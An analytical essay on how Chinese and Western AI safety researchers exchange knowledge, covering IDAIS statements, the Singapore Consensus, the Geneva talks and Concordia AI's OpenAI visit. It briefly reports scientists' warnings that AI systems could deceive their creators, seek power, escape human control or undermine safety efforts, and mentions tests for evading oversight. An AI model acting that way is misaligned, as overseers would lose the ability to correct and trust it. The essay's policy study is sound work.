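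An analyst at Concordia AI answered that the organization had just finished the first lecture series on alignment in China. The six speakers all worked in the West, and included Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. Concordia AI translated several English works on alignment to advertise the series. The lectures let people in China hear a frontier lab's safety researcher without leaving the country, although a speaker is unlikely to reveal much unpublished work in a lecture to strangers.

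Universities now teach the subject as well. *Alignment and AI Safety*, a lecture by the philosopher Yan for a course at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has an English title and mostly Chinese slides. It goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about automation. Peking University offers Zhu's course *Large Language Models and Alignment*. Tsinghua University's *Safety of Large Language Models*, a course on adversarial attacks and alignment, ran for five mornings in April 2025 and was open to graduate students and engineers. The university described it in English.

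The Swarma Club, a Chinese science community, runs reading groups in Chinese. More than 100 people joined one called "AI by Complexity", which an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, helped start. Its members use ideas from physics and network science to understand how large models work. Their work is closer to interpretability than to alignment, and the organisers don't present it as a safety group.

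### The newsletters

Very few people regularly translate in the other direction. Ding, an assistant professor at George Washington University, publishes ChinAI roughly once a week, lets readers vote on what he translates, and makes every issue free. For the CAICT report, he translated the slides with its main findings, starting with half of them, and asked for volunteers to help with the full text.

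Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* is more of a digest. Between late May and the end of October 2026 it published 12 items, on subjects such as how DeepSeek stops its agents from cheating in training and what new export controls mean for open-weight models. Its writers usually add a paragraph on what the news implies, which helps readers who are unfamiliar with Chinese ministries. But Concordia AI is part of the field it covers, and several of the 12 items announce its own reports and events. Most of its Western readers, unlike Ding, can't check its account against the Chinese sources.

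CSET's full, annotated translations can take a long time. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* shows that CSET translated one document between February and April 2024, within five weeks of its publication, but took 15 months to translate guidelines published that July. CSET's English version of the generative AI standard came out 13 months after the Chinese government issued the standard, and nearly seven months after companies had to start following it.

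### What machine translation has and hasn't solved

Those delays matter much less than they would have five years ago. A researcher in Oxford can now use a language model to translate a Chinese standard into English within minutes on the day it's published. Even in 2022, someone in jskatt's discussion used Google Translate and found that a Chinese association for AGI seemed more interested in AI capabilities than in safety. Chinese models also translate English into Chinese well, so Chinese researchers don't need GPT or Claude for that.

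Finding the right document is still difficult, even for people who read Chinese. Ding reads Chinese and follows CAICT closely, but in 2025 he concluded that the institute had narrowed its safety tests mostly to hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. He later discovered that he had missed its detailed tests of coding models, as he explained in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

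Software also can't remove the ambiguity in *anquan*. A model that translates the standard will write "safety" or "security", probably so fluently that the reader doesn't notice the choice. CSET's translators added a note about it, and another explaining that "foreign" training data includes data from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. A reader can ask a model for notes like these, but must first suspect that a term needs explaining.

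Translations can also get names wrong. The Chinese version of a podcast page from the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York, calls Concordia AI 协和, which many Chinese readers know as the name of a Beijing hospital. Concordia AI's real Chinese name is 安远, so a reader who searched for 协和 would have trouble finding the organisation.

Software can also interpret video calls. But an engineer is less likely to mention a failed experiment while a program transcribes every word, so researchers who want candid answers still do better meeting in person and speaking a shared language.

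## Scientists' dialogues: the IDAIS meetings, the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

The best-known regular meeting of senior Chinese and Western AI scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Four people convened the first in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Four more meetings have followed, and each has produced a signed statement. Many of the same people also work on two longer documents, the Singapore Consensus and the *International AI Safety Report*.

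### The first four meetings

The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, organises IDAIS. Its founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, helped develop the first meeting. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, a safety research group in Berkeley, and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Heide had earlier studied Chinese AI policy at several institutes, including MERICS. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

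The scientists first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the meeting to 18–20 October, while IDAIS gives 31 October, which is probably when the group released its statement, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The statement was fairly general. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from Russell's research centre, CHAI, quotes the scientists' call for an international process to coordinate on advanced AI. They also warned that people could easily bypass developers' safety filters and that future systems might escape human control.

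The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) co-hosted the second meeting in March 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This time the scientists agreed on specific "red lines", which would prohibit AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Another red line, quoted by Silicon UK, covered systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. On the second day the group presented the list to senior Chinese officials and chief executives.

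The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, co-hosted the third meeting in Venice in September 2024. The scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed an international body to bring national safety authorities together. They also wanted states to require outside audits before a model's release, with auditors given enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to check the developer's claims. Very few researchers anywhere have such access. The scientists also proposed independent research funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

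In July 2025 the Safe AI Forum met in Shanghai with two local partners, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. The meeting was about deception by AI systems. In a statement, the signatories wrote that some systems could already undermine their creators' safety efforts and had shown a tendency to do so. A dozen of them had also signed the Beijing statement 16 months earlier, which proposed banning such systems. In Shanghai, the signatories asked for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that an international body could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design.

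### London and the warning about cyberattacks

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, co-hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, gives the full statement in English and Chinese. The signatories expected that within a year, people or groups "with minimal capacity" and no government backing would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities. Their examples were attacks that had once needed a well-resourced team, such as shutting down hospitals, water supplies or air traffic control.

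As evidence, they said that frontier systems could finish coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. "Some damage is now likely," they wrote, because preparation had lagged, but urgent action could still keep it from harming society as a whole.

The forecast runs to April 2027 and will be hard to score. If a lone criminal used an AI agent to shut down one hospital's computer network, some readers would call that a state-level ability and others wouldn't. The signatories also did not name the models or tests behind their claims, so readers have to look elsewhere for the evidence.

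In Beijing in 2024, the scientists wanted to prevent anyone from building a system that could carry out serious cyberattacks. In 2026 they wrote that some systems could already execute offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and they mostly discussed how to limit the harm. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing before release, and to write them into law. They also recommended that developers give trusted defenders early access to models, so that they can repair weaknesses before criminals find them, and check the identities of people who use the models with the most advanced abilities.

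The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to beating them at planning experiments and solving laboratory problems. They recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models, because nobody can recall those models after release. They also wanted countries to coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

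Some of these measures could make it harder for safety researchers in China to study Western models. For now, the signatories would limit the most dangerous biological capabilities to "validated users", such as researchers at vetted institutions, but they did not say who would vet a Chinese university that wanted to study an American model. They also asked the leading AI countries, particularly the United States and China, to develop their own capacity to test frontier systems, which China could do using only Chinese models.

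The English and Chinese versions of the statement also differ. The English text ends with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Some damage described as "likely" in English is described as hard to avoid in Chinese. These are probably translation mistakes, since the recommendations are the same in both languages. But officials in Beijing and London could still quote the statement accurately and disagree about the numbers.

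### Who signs

IDAIS lists the signatories of the first four statements, most with their jobs. Some of the jobs listed date from after the signing, so the count below could misclassify anyone who had changed jobs. The count treats people based in mainland China as Chinese signatories, and Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun as Chinese frontier labs.

| Meeting | Signatories | Based in mainland China | At a Western frontier lab | At a Chinese frontier lab |
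|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 1 | 1 |

The 43 Chinese signatures came from 25 people, 11 of whom signed more than once. Yao signed all four statements. Five others signed three: Zhang Ya-Qin; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and Zhang HongJiang, BAAI's founding chairman. The Venice figure may be one too low, because Zhang Ya-Qin took part but isn't on the list. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin on the Chinese side.

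Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is the only one of the 33 signatories from outside mainland China whom IDAIS lists at a frontier lab. The lists include nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, advised Elon Musk's xAI but ran a separate non-profit. Geoffrey Hinton, another signatory, had left Google in 2023.

Four of the 25 Chinese signatories are listed at frontier labs: Zhipu's chief executive and its chief scientist, ByteDance's head of research and a co-founder of StepFun. The number rises to seven if we include people from BAAI, which *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) called one of the leading developers of frontier models. IDAIS may therefore do more to introduce Western professors to Chinese developers than Chinese professors to American developers, especially as the groups in Beijing and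 Shanghai also met executives who didn't sign.

Most of the Chinese signatories are deans, directors, founders or senior professors. Judging by their job titles, six of the 25 look more like working researchers. Three were research scientists at Shanghai AI Laboratory, two were assistant professors at Peking University and Tsinghua, and one was an associate professor at Fudan. None of the six signed in Oxford and only one did in Beijing, but four signed in Venice and four in Shanghai. The only student on any of the lists, Chen Xin, was at ETH Zurich.

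Doctoral students are unlikely to be invited, whether they study in Hangzhou or Leeds, as the ordinary-outsider hypothesis predicts. But two of the six researchers, He Tianxing of Tsinghua and Lu Chaochao of Shanghai AI Laboratory, have had a better opportunity than most Western academics. They signed both of the statements that Anthropic's Bowman signed, so they have probably spent several days in meetings with him. The signatory lists can't confirm this, because signing and attending are not quite the same. For example, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory.

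IDAIS may also help people who never attend. In March 2026, a delegation led by Heide visited Tsinghua's College of AI and held a safety seminar with Yao and other experts. Tsinghua IIIS reported the visit but gave no details of the discussion.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government convenes a larger dialogue with more lab staff. On 26 April 2025 it brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries to agree on priorities for technical safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) presented the result 12 days later. It lists contributors from Google DeepMind (four), OpenAI (two) and Anthropic (one), as well as 15 from Chinese universities, institutes and Concordia AI, but nobody from a Chinese AI company.

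Nine of those 15 had signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, so the conference reached people IDAIS had missed. Singapore is also easier for them to visit than California, because it has let Chinese citizens stay for up to 30 days without a visa since February 2024.

A planning committee of eight, including Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, prepared a draft before the conference. It drew on the first *International AI Safety Report* and on research agendas already published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Participants then commented in writing and in person over several rounds. The final document has a glossary because experts use the same terms differently. It also identifies areas of mutual interest, where rival companies might gain by sharing information, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety.

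Chinese developers joined for the second edition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists one contributor each from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Of the three leading Western labs, Anthropic has two contributors, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have one each. No contributors are listed from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. Five of the 14 steering committee members work in China, and one of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, works for Concordia AI.

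The 2026 edition also comes with a companion report on AI agents, for which frontier developers described their own safety practices. These descriptions are a better sign of technical exchange than anything in the IDAIS statements. An engineer at Ant Group who is deciding how much an agent may do without permission could learn a good deal from how other companies handle the question. But each company chose what to contribute, and everyone involved knew the report would be public. According to the report, sharing is likely to work mainly outside areas of sensitive intellectual property.

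Junior researchers have had at least one way to take part. According to Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, anyone could apply to a follow-up workshop in Singapore, subject to the hosts' approval, and 38 people planned to attend. Applicants from China presumably had to cover their airfare.

### The International AI Safety Report

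The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, summarises the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The 29 countries include China but not the United States.

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are among the report's 24 senior advisers. The writing team has more than 30 members, but only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is listed with a Chinese employer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thank 18 companies for reviewing the draft. These include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Naver and LG from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, but none is from mainland China.

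The review process may informally pass information from the labs to the report's writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The advisory panel, the senior advisers and representatives of companies and civil society then comment on a consolidated draft, and the writers decide what to change. A writer could learn something if, for example, someone at OpenAI objected to a sentence about how well a safeguard works. Ng may therefore have seen more of the labs' private reactions than most academics in either country. Yao, Zhang and China's nominee would have read the draft early, but they would have learned little from it about unpublished results, because the report summarises existing research.

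No Chinese company had the same opportunity to correct the text, so the writers had to rely on others to notice any mistakes about how DeepSeek or Alibaba tests its models.

### The Pugwash comparison

Supporters of IDAIS often compare it to the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons, and two years later about 30 people met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits the conferences with influencing several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He edits *Noema*, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting. The Beijing signatories similarly wrote that scientists and governments had together helped avert a nuclear catastrophe.

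Gardels thinks commercial and military pressures have given control of AI to "the most ambitious and least cautious". In his view, only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to correct this. His argument is strongest for people like Hinton and Bengio, whose research made modern AI possible and who can criticise the companies freely.

But scientists can understand how neural networks work without knowing what happened in a lab's latest safety tests. Some of the physicists at Pugwash, such as Leo Szilard and Joseph Rotblat, had worked on the American atomic bomb. The equivalent at IDAIS would be current or recent staff of frontier labs, and the signatory lists include few of them. IDAIS may still influence governments as Pugwash did, but it's less likely to spread technical knowledge.

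Soviet scientists at Pugwash had closer ties to their government than the Americans did. Guest and colleagues expected the same of Chinese participants in AI dialogues, and warned that it might limit what they could say. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) supports talks led by scientists because they can make the subject less political, but adds that policymakers can co-opt independent experts, or blame them, for their own purposes. Close ties to government also help, since the scientists need officials to act on their recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment describes the creation of CnAISDA, China's safety network, as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks. Some of these experts regularly attend IDAIS meetings.

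### Whether technical knowledge changes hands

People who attended these meetings mostly report agreement. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part in Beijing, described "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines, according to Silicon UK. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the Beijing statement. It also reports that scientists there shared their research agendas, which is the closest thing to technical exchange in its accounts. A research agenda can include unpublished plans, but neither IDAIS nor Ord mentions anyone sharing a lab's results.

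The statements contain no sign of unpublished lab data either. That is only weak evidence that none was shared, because the participants would have left confidential results out of a public statement even if they had discussed them privately.

Guest and colleagues provide better evidence in their guide for people who organise safety dialogues. Heide, one of the three authors, later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. Guest and colleagues worried that participants might spread knowledge of how to build more powerful AI, which could speed up development, give dangerous abilities to more people, and make companies unwilling to let their staff attend. The guide therefore suggests that organisers consider rules against sharing technical specifics, choose people who will follow them, and concentrate on conceptual questions.

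Such rules would also keep out much of the safety knowledge that Chinese researchers lack. Explaining why a method for making a model honest failed usually means describing how the lab trained the model, which could help a competitor. The guide doesn't show which rules IDAIS adopted, but it suggests that the organisers may have intended the dialogues to produce agreed statements and little technical exchange, which a critic might complain about.

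The guide did recommend that facilitators tell participants about relevant technical findings that not everyone might know. It also suggested that organisers encourage participants to socialise, to build trust. It gave arguments both for inviting newcomers, who would widen the network, and for inviting the same people again, which could strengthen relationships. Lu Chaochao might now feel able to email Bowman about a strange test result, for example, and Bowman might tell him whether it looked familiar. Nobody outside would know about such an exchange, and it could be more useful to Lu than the meeting's statement.

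Shortly after the Shanghai meeting, Hinton spoke at the World AI Conference in the same city. He suggested that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. Governments could agree to that, but companies would have to agree too, because they do much of the relevant research.

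## Private meetings between American labs and Chinese experts: Geneva in 2023 and San Francisco in 2026

IDAIS publishes its statements with the signatories' names, but few of the signatories work at American frontier labs. Staff from these labs have also met Chinese experts at private meetings that produced no statement. Of these, the press later reported on two meetings in Geneva in 2023 and a Chinese group's visit to OpenAI in October 2026.

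### The Geneva meetings of 2023

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The Financial Times made the meetings public on 11 January 2024, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarises its report.

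The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mostly in the Middle East and North Africa, convened both meetings. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, wanted "key US and Chinese actors" to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI models used across borders, according to *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (Cohen, 2024).

The meetings were kept secret from the public, but an unnamed negotiator who attended told the Financial Times that the organisers had first briefed the White House and British and Chinese officials. Other outlets repeated this, but all relied on the Financial Times report. When the newspaper asked about the talks, the Chinese embassy in London said only that China supports efforts to discuss AI governance and develop standards.

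ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend either, DailyAI reported. Chinese companies were often missing from international safety efforts at the time. When leading developers signed voluntary safety commitments in May 2024, Zhipu AI was the only Chinese frontier company among them, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted.

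The companies' absence may have helped Chinese safety researchers. If an Anthropic scientist mentioned an unpublished result in Geneva, it would have reached academics and institute staff, who have fewer other ways to learn such things than Baidu does. The scientist may also have spoken more freely without a competitor in the room. But the press reports don't name the Chinese participants, so outsiders can't tell whether they were working researchers or deans and policy scholars.

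Participants discussed investment in safety research and the risks of AI, including misinformation and threats to social cohesion. They also discussed policy proposals connected with the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, and Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. One attendee thought international safety standards would be impossible "without agreement between this set of actors", and that if these actors agreed, others would follow.

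A negotiator told the Financial Times that the participants planned further meetings, focused more on scientific and technical proposals for making AI systems fit each society's laws and culture. This suggests that the first two meetings were mostly about policy. No public account of the later meetings seems to exist, so they may not have taken place.

### Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI

In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety. Politico reported the visit on 18 November (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). Concordia AI also met technology companies in New York and Washington, took part in events around the UN General Assembly, and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley.

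OpenAI had already been publicly open to contact. In September, one of its executives was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China on AI and saw communication as a place to start, according to *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China* (Capelouto, 2026).

Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia AI, although Maxwell doesn't report when or on what subject. Anthropic did not respond to Politico's requests for comment, which is little evidence either way about whether it met the visitors. It sent people to Geneva in 2023, and its employee Sam Bowman later signed two IDAIS statements. Since then the company has extended its ban on Chinese customers and accused several Chinese developers of distillation, so it may now be more cautious about such meetings.

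Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, and Kwan Yee Ng, who runs its international work, said the American discussions covered Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems. Ng said American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

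Many people at American labs had assumed they knew the answers. About a year earlier, Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, attended a conference in Berkeley that included technical staff from frontier labs. In the introduction to *Chinese AI*, the podcast's interview with Tse, he said that many discussions there took for granted that China would never slow down, and some that it didn't care about safety at all. A lab employee who believes this has less reason to support caution at home, so an informed answer could affect what American labs do.

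No public account records the answer Tse and Ng gave at OpenAI. Public answers from China have been mostly negative. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September the foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". On 2 December, the government adviser Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays his remarks from the South China Morning Post.

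Gao Wen also co-wrote a 2021 article on the risks of artificial general intelligence. Someone who knew only his speech might think he had never considered those risks, but an American who knew only the article would probably have expected him to favour a slowdown. Other senior Chinese figures sound more open to cooperation. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. A good briefing would have to distinguish wanting to cooperate on risks from agreeing to slow down.

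### Whether OpenAI told the visitors anything

Only the visitors are known to have shared information at OpenAI. Maxwell doesn't report their hosts telling them anything technical. The headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter up to the end of October don't mention the visit. Someone may have told Tse or Ng about an unpublished result over lunch, but there is no public evidence of it.

OpenAI's employees had good reasons to be careful. They are presumably under confidentiality agreements, and the Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models in June had just shown that the government might treat a foreigner's access to a model as an export. They might also have disclosed capabilities by accident, a risk that *Topics for Track IIs*, IAPS's guide to unofficial US–China talks, warns about.

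Still, IAPS thinks that participants in such talks can share some technical work, such as how to test for abilities that would help a misaligned system evade human oversight. An OpenAI engineer could have explained such a test to Concordia AI without revealing how to train a better model, and Concordia AI could have used what it learned in its own tests of models for loss of control.

The two sides also have different things to offer. Much of what Concordia AI tells Western audiences is already public in Chinese. In an earlier briefing for a Western safety audience, Ng said that Concordia AI had identified six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on AGI or large models, and compared what those policies contained. An OpenAI employee who read Chinese could have found the same documents in about a week, but a researcher in Beijing could not learn from public sources which honesty training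 methods failed at OpenAI last spring. If both sides at a meeting share only what is public, the Americans therefore learn more that is new to them.

The visitors did learn something when technical staff asked whether China would match an American slowdown. The staff are probably taking the idea seriously, and Tse and Ng can tell people in Beijing so. That could matter a great deal to a Chinese official who assumes that American talk of slowing down is a trick, though it would be less useful to a doctoral student at Fudan who is trying to work out why a safeguard fails.

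By the test of access set out earlier, Concordia AI has unusually good contact with people at the labs. It has briefed OpenAI's technical staff, which a typical professor in Leeds has never done. But Apollo Research, the closest Western comparison, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic on whether to release it. Nothing public suggests that an American lab has given Concordia AI a model before release, so it seems to have less access to unpublished results and less influence than Apollo.

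### How a broker works

Concordia AI acts as a broker between people who have reasons to distrust each other or wouldn't know whom to call. Its value to each side depends on its standing with the other. OpenAI wants to hear from Tse partly because Concordia AI takes part in China's standards committees, advises government bodies and helps leading Chinese labs write safety frameworks. Chinese institutions have more reason to listen to Tse if OpenAI's staff also listen to him.

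Tse built these relationships over about ten years. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he began in AI at Tsinghua, then became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and presented his work at Google DeepMind. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on the social effects and release of early language models such as GPT-2. He then returned to Beijing, worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and founded Concordia AI. He was still affiliated with the Centre in April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025).

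Tse's work on GPT-2 is the clearest case of a future Chinese safety leader advising an American lab on its decisions, although he did not say what effect his advice had. A younger researcher would find it hard to repeat his career, because the visa problems and travel limits of recent years make it less likely that a student from Tsinghua will spend time in Oxford and San Francisco, make friends there and come home.

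A broker cannot pass on everything it hears. In a hypothetical case, an OpenAI researcher tells Ng privately that a method for monitoring AI agents has stopped working on an unreleased model. A team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has worked closely with Concordia AI, is about to spend six months on the same method. If Ng warns the team and OpenAI finds out, OpenAI may never invite her again, but if she says nothing, the team wastes its time. She could ask the OpenAI researcher for permission to tell the team, or introduce the two researchers and let them decide what to share. The introduction is probably the most useful thing she can offer, because it doesn't require her to repeat a secret.

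The same limits apply to what brokers learn in China. A Chinese regulator who tells Tse about a draft rule will expect him not to describe it in San Francisco. Brokers therefore mainly share public facts and their own judgement, and introduce people to each other.

Unofficial talks can be useful even when trust is low. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, runs a long-standing dialogue with Tsinghua on AI and national security. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Edelman, who used to work in government, said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that such talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". A visit by Concordia AI can work similarly, since neither OpenAI nor a Chinese ministry has to endorse what anyone suggested.

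### Depending on a few people

Relying on a few brokers makes it easy for one person's view to become everyone's. Ng briefs American labs and contributes to the *International AI Safety Report*. She has also managed Concordia AI's work with the UN, global AI summits and unofficial dialogues, and is affiliated with an Oxford research group, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. If she misjudged how much a Chinese company cared about loss of control, an American researcher might encounter her error in a briefing, a report and a conference talk, and take it for three independent opinions.

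The people a broker knows also shape what it reports. Concern about advanced AI in China began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and those scientists and their colleagues are natural contacts for Concordia AI. Engineers who consider the subject a distraction are less likely to attend its forums. Tse has argued in *Time* magazine that China takes AI safety seriously and that the United States must too. He may be right, and he has better evidence than most people, but a lab that hears mainly from him will hear more arguments for that view than against it.

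Labenz acknowledged that he was relying on Tse's account, because he had never been to China and had missed a conference there that he'd hoped to attend. He thought the interview was an important correction to American assumptions but not definitive.

American labs could put their questions to more Chinese organisations. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment maps which organisations are best placed to discuss which subjects, though he warns that outsiders find the internal politics very hard to understand. Concordia AI is a good choice for questions about safety research or draft standards, but like other outside experts, it may have to guess whether China's leaders would agree to a slowdown.

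Researchers can also turn to brokers other than Concordia AI, which counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. In October 2025 the China-U.S. Green Fund and its American partner, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, held the eighth round of their talks on the digital economy in Beijing, with AI on the agenda. Former officials took part alongside experts from universities, think tanks and industry, according to the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Experts with close government ties met in Thailand in May 2024 as part of another series, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). These channels reduce the dependence on Concordia AI for policy questions. They probably help less when a researcher wants to discuss a failed experiment,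 because former officials and policy experts rarely have experiments of their own to discuss.

### Independence and funding

American critics of such meetings mostly object to the Chinese participants' ties to the state. Cohen, writing for the Daily Caller News Foundation, called Tsinghua "CCP-backed", after the Chinese Communist Party, and described the Geneva talks as covert. The label is a poor guide to what an individual professor will do. Tsinghua, like most leading Chinese universities, is public, so a rule against state-backed institutions would exclude nearly everyone worth talking to. But the concern about state ties is reasonable, because a Tsinghua professor may be unable to refuse if officials ask what Anthropic's staff said, whatever he promised in Geneva.

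Concordia AI isn't a state institute, and Tse calls it an "independent social enterprise", but it works closely with the state. When Labenz compared it to FAR.AI, the Berkeley research group, Tse agreed that their missions had much in common but said that Concordia AI was also heavily involved in national policy and standards. An organisation can advise a government honestly without taking orders from it, but it would find it hard to criticise that government sharply in San Francisco and keep its place on the committees in Beijing, and American listeners should allow for that.

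Officials in Beijing could have the opposite worry, that Chinese experts reveal too much to American labs. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued in July 2026 that AI safety talks between the two governments would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official who read this might well wonder what Concordia AI tells OpenAI. Foreign funding would make the suspicion worse, especially as Chinese state media called the American proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook".

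It is hard to judge how much either worry applies to Concordia AI's funding. Tse described the organisation's mission and activities to Labenz but did not mention who paid for them, and Maxwell's account of the American visits doesn't name any funders either. The term "social enterprise" suggests that some income may come from paid work, which would raise a further question if the clients included companies whose models Concordia AI tests.

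Some Western organisations say more about their funding and confidentiality terms. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for commercial developers, and to state when paid work has informed its research. It may sign non-disclosure agreements, but keeps the right to publish findings that contain no confidential information. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

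Concordia AI would risk more by being equally open. It could attract suspicion in Beijing if it named a foreign foundation as a funder, or lose invitations in San Francisco if the Chinese government turned out to be a client. It could still publish the share of its income that comes from AI developers, which would help readers judge its safety ratings without either risk.

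## China's national AI safety network: CnAISDA and the bodies around it

CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of eight universities, laboratories and state think tanks. Its leaders include some of China's most prominent AI scientists. It claims to officially represent China abroad, which Concordia AI doesn't do when it visits San Francisco, although it advises government bodies in Beijing. But researchers who want to affect how Chinese companies test their models mostly have to work through CAICT, a think tank, and TC260, a standards committee.

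### How China got a safety institute

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits the creation of CnAISDA to a small group of people with connections both abroad and in the Chinese government. The account is based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and news reports.

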